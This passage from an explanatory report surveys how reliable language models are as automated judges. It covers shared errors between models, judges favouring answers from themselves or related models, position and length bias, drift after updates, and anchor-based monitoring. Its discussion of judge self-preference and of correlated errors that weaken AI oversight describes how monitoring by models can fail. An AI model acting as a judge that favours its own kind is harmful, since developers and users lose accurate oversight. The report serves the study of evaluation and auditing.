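If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the 1,000 questions, which is 60. They are both wrong on 150, which is 90 more than expected. *Error consistency*, an older measure from research on image recognition, is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model is right or wrong. Observed agreement is 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80, and chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47, compared with 0 for independent errors.

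Two models can be wrong in different ways, so CAPA, the measure introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), counts agreement only when both choose the same option. Suppose two models each answer 750 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, with 650 that both get right and 150 that both get wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 100 of those 150, observed agreement is 0.75. By chance, both would be right with probability 0.56 and both wrong with probability 0.06, and two wrong models would choose the same one of three wrong options a third of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. CAPA divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, which gives 0.17/0.42, or 0.40. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51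 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options count as nearly alike.

Now suppose the judge grades the system by accepting any answer that matches its own. It accepts the 650 answers that both got right and the 100 shared mistakes, so the system scores 75%, 5 points above its true accuracy. A second system that is also right 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the judge's, would have 560 correct answers and 20 shared mistakes accepted, for a score of 58%. The judge puts the first system 17 points ahead although the two are equally accurate.

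In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

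Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the best model from each company served as a judge, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because a judge that relies on its own answer marks a system down whenever the system correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong.

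Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake. Such cases probably make up a larger share of strong models' recorded errors, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

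Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores depend on how similar the judged model is to the judge. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct solutions. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judges' scores correlated strongly with CAPA, the similarity measure, at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation arose because strong models resemble strong judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

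Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models had become more alike as the models improved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) later found shared errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). But forecasting differs from judging in that when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation does not come from flaws in the models.

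### Tests an auditor can run

The simplest test, which needs no labels, is to have every judge score every system and look for judges that give unusually high scores to related systems. In this invented example, systems A, B and C run on the same models as judges A, B and C, respectively.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 82 | 70 | 64 |
| Judge B | 68 | 70 | 58 |
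| Judge C | 70 | 66 | 60 |

Judge A's scores are high overall, which could be leniency, but the gaps between systems are more revealing. Judge A puts system A 18 points ahead of system C, while the other two judges put it 10 points ahead, so judge A seems to give its related system 8 extra points. By the same reasoning, judge B gives system B 6 extra points.

A table like this can't detect a bias that all the judges share, so the auditor should add a row of trusted labels if possible. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) does this with reading-comprehension questions that have an answer key. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but won only 66% according to the key. Weaker models underrated their own answers.

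If the questions have known answers, the auditor can also have the judge solve them and count how many more errors it shares with each system than chance would predict. This takes one extra run of the judge and shows which system's mistakes the judge is most likely to miss.

Hiding which model wrote each answer is a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough to eliminate self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues report self-preference in judges that were shown unlabelled answers, as do Mahbub and Feng.

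Changing an answer's text can reveal whether a judge responds to style. Mahbub and Feng took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, and had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model remove the style, formatting or characteristic wording of their student models' answers. They also tried several remedies on human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's student models, and measured *error bias*, which is how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students over their opponents than the reverse.

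| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms, Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Own wrong answer chosen | 73% | 66% |
| Two synonyms, Kimi K2 as judge | Own wrong answer chosen | 71% | 68% |
| Two synonyms, GLM-4.5-Air as judge | Own wrong answer chosen | 39% | 36% |
| Style removed, GPT-4o's and Gemini's students | Preference leakage score | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Formatting removed, the same students | Preference leakage score | 17.5% | 9.8% |
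| Wording changed, the same students | Preference leakage score | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| Answers paraphrased, GPT-4's students | Error bias | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Scores corrected with held-out examples, GPT-4's students | Error bias | 17.8 | 7.3 |

The synonyms had a small but consistent effect. The drop was not just a response to worse writing, because human raters found the edited answers as good as the originals, and the same edits affected judges much less when another model had written the answer. Across all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

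Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, but self-preference increased. Their explanation is that a judge without stylistic clues chooses the answer it agrees with, which is its own even when that answer is wrong. Rewriting can't remove that kind of preference without changing what the answer claims.

In the harmful cases, Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge choosing an answer and labelling it as its own. This may not mean that self-recognition causes the favouritism, because a judge that rates an answer as correct may label it as its own for that reason. Mistral-Small-24B recognised its own answers in only 8% of pairs, but it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time.

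The last two rows of the table matter most to a developer because they compare the judge with people. Paraphrasing roughly halved the leakage score for one pairing in the earlier test, but it didn't reduce the judge's errors here. The tests used different models and data, so the results don't contradict each other, but a judge that becomes less partial to one style doesn't necessarily become more accurate. The correction that did work relied on tuning examples, so an auditor would need separate examples to check the result.

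Dietz and colleagues suggest that panels of judges decide by majority vote, leaving out any judge related to the system being graded. The rule takes little effort and guards against the most obvious favouritism, but it requires knowing which models are related, and most companies don't disclose their training data. It also does nothing about mistakes that unrelated models share, or about wrong answers that training has made convincing to several model families, as in Zhou's experiments.

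### Evaluators paid by those they evaluate

Organisations that evaluate AI systems can have a financial reason to be lenient. Before 2008, issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term *evaluator capture* for the risk that such dependence makes an evaluator less informative, and explores it in a simulated market of AI companies, funders and evaluators. In the capture scenario, the evaluator becomes a company that earns part of its budget from the fees AI companies pay to submit their models. Based on a simpler rule-based version, the researchers hypothesised that this would shift market share toward companies that invest in safety. Runs in which language models made the decisions did not support this hypothesis, but they used only two random seeds, so they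 can't establish the opposite either.

A simulation like this can show what follows from assumptions about fees and incentives, and whether a result holds when those assumptions change. To learn how often real evaluators give in to their customers, researchers would need real verdicts, for example from evaluators with different sources of income who had graded the same systems. They could then check whether an evaluator is more generous to the companies that pay it than other evaluators are, as an auditor does with a table of judges and systems.

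## Large audits of off-the-shelf judges for bias

A judge with no connection to the systems it compares can still favour the answer it reads first, the longer answer or the one with more headings. Biases like these can distort a comparison between any two systems. Researchers have tested dozens of commercial and open models for such biases, mostly on tasks where the judge picks the better of two answers.

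### The swap test

To test for position bias, an auditor shows the judge every pair of answers in both orders. The answers stay the same, so a fair judge should pick the same one both times.

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a new version of its assistant is better than the old one. A judge reads 100 pairs of replies, each in both orders.

| The judge's two verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New version's reply both times | 45 |
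| Old version's reply both times | 37 |
| First reply both times | 14 |
| Second reply both times | 4 |

The order changed the verdict in 18 pairs, so the *flip rate* is 18%. The new version would have won 45 + 14 = 59 comparisons if the insurer had always shown it first, but only 49 if the insurer had always shown it second. The *position lean* is the share of verdicts for the first reply minus the share for the second, or 55% − 45% = 10 points.

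A judge can have a high flip rate without favoring either position if its verdicts on close pairs vary at random. The auditor should also show the judge each pair twice in the *same* order. If 8 of the 100 verdicts change, about 8 of the 18 flips are probably due to chance, perhaps 4 in each direction, and the other 10 to the order.

Judging each pair in both orders and counting it as a tie when the verdict flips keeps position from favouring either version, but the insurer still doesn't know which reply was better in those 18 pairs.

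### Length, formatting and labels

Auditors can test other features in the same way, but it is harder to change them without also changing the quality of the answer.

| Feature | Change | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add sentences that say nothing new | Padding makes an answer slightly worse, so a judge may be right to mark it down |
| Formatting | Turn plain text into a bulleted list with the same words | A list may really help the reader |
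| Authority or source | Attribute the same reply to a senior underwriter or to a trainee | A true label can be evidence of quality |

A sensible person might also trust the underwriter more, so the instructions should tell the judge to grade only the text.

The large audits described here tested the effects of position and length, but not of formatting or labels of authority. The evidence on those comes from smaller experiments with older judges. For example, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of a note about an earlier score, and Li, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of removing formatting. How strongly 2026 judges respond to such features is an open question.

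### Position bias in 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, is the broadest of these audits. It covers 21 models from nine providers, with about 541,000 judgments collected on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. In MT-Bench, people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on correctness instead of taste. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

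The table shows eight of the newer models and, in the last two rows, the two models with the largest position lean. Repeat reliability measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when it is given the same material again, with 1 as the maximum.

| Judge | Position lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
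| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 points | 4.1% | 8.5% | 0.946 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 points | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 points | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
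| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

(The paper defines lean as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus one half. If ties are rare, that number can't exceed half the flip rate, but several published values do. They fit the definition used here, so the table reads them that way.)

Position bias has shrunk from flip rates of 25% to 50% in earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues to below 5% for the best 2026 judges. But newer models aren't necessarily fairer. GPT-4o has a lean of 4.5 points, and GPT-5.4, which is almost two years newer, has a larger one.

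Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges tested for it, and also the largest lean. The paper calls this the consistency–bias paradox, but a judge that always picks the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. MiniMax M2.7, by contrast, flipped often but had hardly any lean and lower reliability, so much of its flipping may be random.

For most of the newest models, the researchers switched off or limited the reasoning that normally comes before an answer. These models may behave differently with reasoning fully enabled.

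### Bigger judges and newer releases

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined what happens when a developer upgrades the judge. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive versions of MiniMax M2. They tested these judges on four human-labeled datasets and used two models from other companies as references.

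| Dataset | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately misleading pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

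A judge nearly twenty times as large was much better on the misleading pairs but no better on two of the other datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, both between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it. But each dataset has only 200 to 2,000 examples, so the tests could easily have missed small improvements.

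Flip rates on LLMBar fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen model to between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax releases. The more accurate of the eight judges flipped less often (correlation −0.96). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote barely helped. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model made almost the same mistakes every time.

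The software around a judge can also create a position bias. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But whenever the software couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer. Nobody logged how often this happened, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the debate.

### Two measurements of length bias that disagree

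Both audits included MiniMax M2.7. Their flip rates for it are similar, at 14.7% in one and 16% to 18% in the other, but their results on length differ.

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7, so they conclude that length bias is now a minor concern under ordinary instructions for comparing two answers. Yang and colleagues instead added a fixed, harmless text to answers and measured how strongly the judge responded. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases.

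The padding test comes closer to changing only one feature of an answer. A correlation across ordinary answers can miss a bias. For instance, if the longer answers in a benchmark happen to be slightly worse, the lower scores a judge gives poor answers can cancel out its bias toward length. Yang and colleagues also used deliberately misleading pairs, which may have made the judges easier to sway.

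The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, even if length had no effect. All the judges read the same pairs, so one lucky sample could explain the small correlations, but so could a calculation error. Until someone runs a padding test on the newest judges, it is too early to say that length bias has disappeared.

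### How well judges agree with people

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than their kappa. The gap was smaller on the other benchmarks.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Raw agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
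| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 79.1% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 69.6% | 0.37 |

As mentioned earlier, the chance rate given in the paper is too low to explain so large a gap. A likelier cause is that the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose people call 200 of 1,000 pairs ties, and a judge always picks a winner. It agrees with people on 680 of the other 800 pairs, which gives a raw agreement of 85%. With the ties included, it agrees on only 68% of the pairs. If it picks each position half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and kappa is

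(0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70. In this example, the correction for chance accounts for 15 points of the gap and the ties for the other 23. A developer can trust these judges more than a kappa of 0.47 suggests if they only have to pick the better of two clearly different answers, but not if they also have to recognise equally good ones.

A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference can move a judge several places, while those on JudgeBench range from 0.27 to 0.88. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on both.

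### Verdicts that change when the request doesn't

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a judge to estimate from partly finished arithmetic solutions whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered minimum standards that the judge had to meet first. The judge did not meet them, and the study became an audit of the judge. The logs contain 52,988 requests, but the main results are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

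In an early version, the judge answered "A" or "B", with one letter meaning "correct". When the researchers swapped the letters' meanings, the judge's ranking of the solutions tended to reverse (median rank correlation −0.63). They then asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which removes most of this bias.

With that correction, the judge's probability estimates typically changed by less than one percentage point when repeated. But when it ranked four solutions to the same problem, the median correlation between repeated rankings was only 0.40, below the required 0.90. In 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong. In those cases the judge gave them almost identical probabilities, so tiny variations could reorder them. In a simulation, even 500 samples per estimate didn't raise the correlation to the required level.

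In a second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers resent 100 requests unchanged a day later and got exactly the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the 99 they had required. The results look much better by other measures, since the top-ranked solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats and 98.6% of pairwise comparisons did not change. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could have called the judge almost perfectly stable.

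Repeats on the same day differed just as much, so the delay didn't cause the differences. Models from four providers also gave varying results when repeated, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%. One likely reason is that providers process many customers' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang ran another model on their own server, with software meant to prevent this. About 99% of its valid rankings were identical when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy.

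Combining several rankings can reduce this kind of noise. In a simulation based on the measured variation, two combined rankings, each made from five repeats, were identical 98% of the time. Majority voting did poorly in the audit by Yang and colleagues because the judge kept making the same mistakes instead of varying at random.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

Many developers ask a judge to grade several qualities before it gives an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the separate grades carry separate information. It used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave a verdict.

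Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the five grades contained little more information than one. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicted each verdict from the five grades. It left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

These numbers probably make the judges look worse than they were. One set of systems ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on almost any criterion. Including it raises the correlations even if the judge distinguishes the criteria perfectly. The instructions also linked two criteria by telling judges that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

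The unexplained variation isn't all noise either. Judges had to decide for each question how much each criterion mattered, so a faithful judge would use different weights for a medical question and a poem, which a single formula can't reproduce. The software also recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a verdict in the judge's reply. This happened in 13% to 17% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-32B in the settings with the highest unexplained variation.

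None of this is visible in the benchmark's final ratings. The benchmark converts verdicts into scores similar to Elo ratings in chess, and the five criteria then explain 99.8% of the differences between systems. Feuer and colleagues regard this as an illusion of stability. Some of the improvement is legitimate, because random variation in single verdicts largely cancels out over 500 questions, but a smooth ranking doesn't reveal a judge's systematic errors.

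### Systems that are close in ability

Developers of automatic benchmarks often support them by showing that they rank chatbots much as people do. This test is easy to pass if it includes both very strong and very weak chatbots. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) repeated the test for pairs of systems with similar scores, using human votes on Chatbot Arena as the reference.

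They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.2 means the two rankings agree on 60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results as these percentages. "Close" means a difference of less than 2 points on the benchmark, or less than 0.5 for MT-Bench, which is about the size of the gains recent papers report.

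| Benchmark | Same order as people, all pairs | Same order as people, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 93% | 60% |
| Arena-Hard | 89% | 60% |
| MixEval | 90% | 69% |
| MT-Bench | 89% | 67% |

A 2-point gain on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new system. Biases also matter most when the difference is this small. If the judge had a position lean of 8 points, as GPT-5.4 does, a developer who always put the new system first could make a small loss look like a gain.

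Judge error explains only part of the drop, because human votes are least certain when two systems are nearly equal. Even an excellent judge would sometimes disagree with the human ranking of such pairs. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger judges might now do better on close pairs.

Another cause is that many of these benchmarks compare every system with the same reference model. If the reference is so strong that two weaker systems lose every comparison, both score zero and their scores don't show which is better. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in human votes. When they ranked systems only by their win rate against a single reference model, the correlation with the full human ranking was below 0.6 for every reference they tried. References close in ability to the tested systems generally worked better.

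### Why a consistent judge without obvious biases can still be wrong

Swapping, padding and repetition show whether a verdict stays the same when it should, but they can't show whether it is correct. Norman and colleagues advise developers to check that a judge with a repeat reliability above 0.95 also has a position bias below 0.10. GPT-4o-mini passes on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.959 and a position bias of 0.047, and its correlation with length is only 0.01. But on JudgeBench it was wrong about a third of the time. Its flip rate was also higher, at 38% compared with 13% on MT-Bench, so a bias test on easy pairs can also miss a bias that appears on hard ones. Following the paper's advice to use at least two different benchmarks would have exposed both problems.

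Judges can also agree without being accurate. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges can agree because they share a preference for surface features, and that giving them the same rubric can artificially raise their agreement.

A judge can repeat the same mistakes even when length and style can't influence its ranking. Zhu and Zhang gave a judge sets of ten identically worded arithmetic solutions, one correct and nine with a planted error. Over four repetitions, the judge was inconsistent on only 2.5% of the pairs of correct and wrong solutions. Yet it failed to rank the correct solution higher in 12% of all comparisons, and in about 20% of those where the error changed the result by less than a tenth.

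Larger errors weren't reliably easier to catch. The kind of error mattered more than its size. In one group of large errors, where a number was off by one, the judge preferred the correct solution only a third of the time.

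## Judges that change and judges that go out of date

Developers rely on the same judge for months, and the judge can change in that time. Suppose the insurer's assistant averages 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 in March and 0.74 in April. The assistant may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter after an update to its model. If the insurer guesses wrong, it either withdraws a working product or leaves a faulty one in service.

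A judge can also become less reliable without changing. If it learned to grade on answers from older systems, it may make more mistakes on answers from a better one.

### Anchors that only the judge can move

Li distinguishes a worse product from a changed judge by having the judge score human-labelled anchors alongside the live traffic. After every fifth live item, the current judge scores one of 200 anchors, drawn at random. The anchors and their labels stay fixed, so changes in the product can't affect the result. If the average gap between the judge's scores and the labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge, its prompt or the software around it has changed.

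The difficulty is deciding how much movement chance allows when someone checks after every anchor. Li's solution works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Before each anchor she chooses a stake, knowing only the earlier results. The anchor then multiplies her money by

1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap).

The gap is the judge's score minus the human label, and the usual gap is the average gap over all the anchors before monitoring began. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, because each anchor multiplies the player's money by exactly 1 on average. In a fair game, the chance that she ever turns €1 into €100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long she plays or how often she counts her money. Her winnings therefore measure the evidence that the judge has changed, and the team can check them at any time.

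In Li's main experiment, the judge scores five qualities. For each quality, one gambler bets on a stricter judge and another on a more lenient one. The alarm sounds when any of the ten gamblers reaches €100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

For example, suppose the usual gap is 0.05 and the gambler's stake is 0.5. The judge gives 0.50 to an anchor labelled 0.75, so the gap is −0.25. That is 0.30 below the usual gap, so her €1 becomes €1.15. The judge then gives 0.75 to an anchor labelled 0.50. This gap is 0.20 above the usual one, so her money falls to about €1.04. If an update has made the judge stricter by 0.15 on average, and single gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25, her money typically grows by about 7% per anchor and reaches €100 after about 70 anchors, or 350 live items.

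### Blaming the judge or the product

A second set of bets, the main monitor, covers the product's own scores. A cheap judge scores every live item, the strong judge scores about 30% of them, and the monitor combines the two much as prediction-powered inference does. Each bet is that the average for one quality on one topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Five qualities and six topics make 30 bets, and the alarm sounds at €300. Li keeps the topics apart because a decline in one can disappear in the overall average. In a test with a mild decline, a monitor that pooled the topics never raised an alarm.

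A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so it can set off both alarms. Li's rule for interpreting them uses a waiting period, called the *guard window*:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the main one, or within the guard window after it, the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window, the product has become worse.

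In one of Li's simulated runs, the judge received stricter instructions after item 300. The anchor alarm went off at item 735, after about 87 anchors, and the main alarm went off at item 1,098. The rule correctly attributed the change to the judge.

The rule would have wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product if the anchor test had been much slower than the main monitor. Li showed this by lowering the judge's scores by 0.25 and using a guard window of 50 items. With 200 anchors and one anchor score per five items, the anchor alarm typically took 120 items, and the rule attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one score per 20 items, the alarm typically took 420 items, and the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A team that pays for a more sensitive main monitor therefore has to score anchors more often or use a longer guard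 window. A longer window adds little to the cost, but it delays the verdict when the product really has become worse.

### Results, costs and limits

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, both with human ratings. One change to the judge replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most qualities. The other kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but added an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt.

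| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model, change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter instructions, judge blamed | 110 of 120 runs | all runs |
| No change, anchor test raised an alarm | 3% of runs | 3% of runs |
| No change, ordinary rolling test raised an alarm | 75% of runs | 67% of runs |

The last row shows why Li needed the bets. The rolling test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, compares recent gaps with the normal level and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. That rate is reasonable for a single test, but the monitor repeats the test after every anchor, up to 240 times in a run. A classical method tuned on unchanged data kept false alarms on the chatbot answers to 8%, but detected the new model in only 8% of runs.

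The successes in the first two rows need some qualification. All 60 runs test the same change of model, each on a different random stream drawn from about 1,500 items. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% for this change, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. Detection fell to 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and one score per 20 items. The rule never classified the new model as a change in the product, but that was partly guaranteed, because the main monitor responds only to falling scores and the new model mostly raised them.

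The stricter instructions were a harder test. The guard needed a window of 300 items to reach 110 correct verdicts, and with a window of 50 it reached 91. For summaries, Li reports 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but the table of results contains only 120 such runs, all correct. In half of the runs with stricter instructions, the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs because nobody can trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. The insurer would still have a faulty product and would find out only after setting a new baseline for the judge.

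Li puts the cost at about 64% of having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. A version costing 21% misses most real declines in the product. These figures don't include the work of labelling the anchors.

More fundamentally, the anchors can reveal a change only on material they contain. Suppose an update makes the judge stricter by 0.2, but only on answers about flood damage. If 10 of the 200 anchors concern floods, the average gap moves by 0.01, and the bets would need thousands of anchor scores to detect it. If no anchors concern floods, the test can't detect the change at all. Li could test each topic separately, but each test would then have fewer anchors. The labels can also become outdated. If the insurer changes its idea of a good answer and adjusts the judge to match,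 the judge's scores will rightly move away from the old labels.

### Changes that an average can hide

Li's test bets on the average gap, so it can miss an update that raises some scores and lowers others. In a preregistered study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) looked for such changes by comparing older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. They had fixed copies of all six versions, so no provider could alter them during the study.

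| Versions | Average change, in standard deviations | Turnover in the top 30% of proposals | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Rescoring the proposals with the same version also changes the top 30% somewhat. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover beyond that for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

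Gemma's average change was small because two large changes partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. It was probably an improvement, since it also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, but no fixed adjustment can make the old scores comparable with the new ones. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays similar. Yang and colleagues found that neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points in accuracy, but two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of pairs.

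The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed defects about as well as before, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. The same version worked normally on code reviews, so a check on code would not have revealed the fault.

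Zhang and Yang propose that, before switching to a new version of a judge, the developer have the old and new versions score a few dozen anchors, which takes about 200 calls. If the new version can no longer separate good anchors from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If the ranking has changed by more than repeated scoring would explain, the developer has to rescore old outputs. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, adjusting them is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then tried them on two further pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two gave different pass/fail verdicts on 12.5% of the anchors. They disagreed on 33% of a larger set of proposals, so the anchor test had identified the type of change but underestimated its size. Adjusting the scores reduced the disagreement to 19%.

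### A fixed judge and newer systems

An anchor monitor also can't show when a judge has gone out of date. An unchanged judge scores last year's answers exactly as it did last year, even if it misjudges most of the product's current answers.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a judge can lose in this way in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three small models as judges, using three training methods. The judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, both written by the same model, and got credit only if they picked the correct one in both orders of presentation. The older answers came from models that solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems, and the newer ones from models that solved 42–50%.

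All nine judges trained on older answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on newer ones. The table shows the three judges trained with DPO, the method Zhou used.

| Judge | Change in accuracy from older to newer answers | Gain on newer answers from training afresh on such answers | Gain on newer answers from continuing the old judge's training |
|---|---|---|---|
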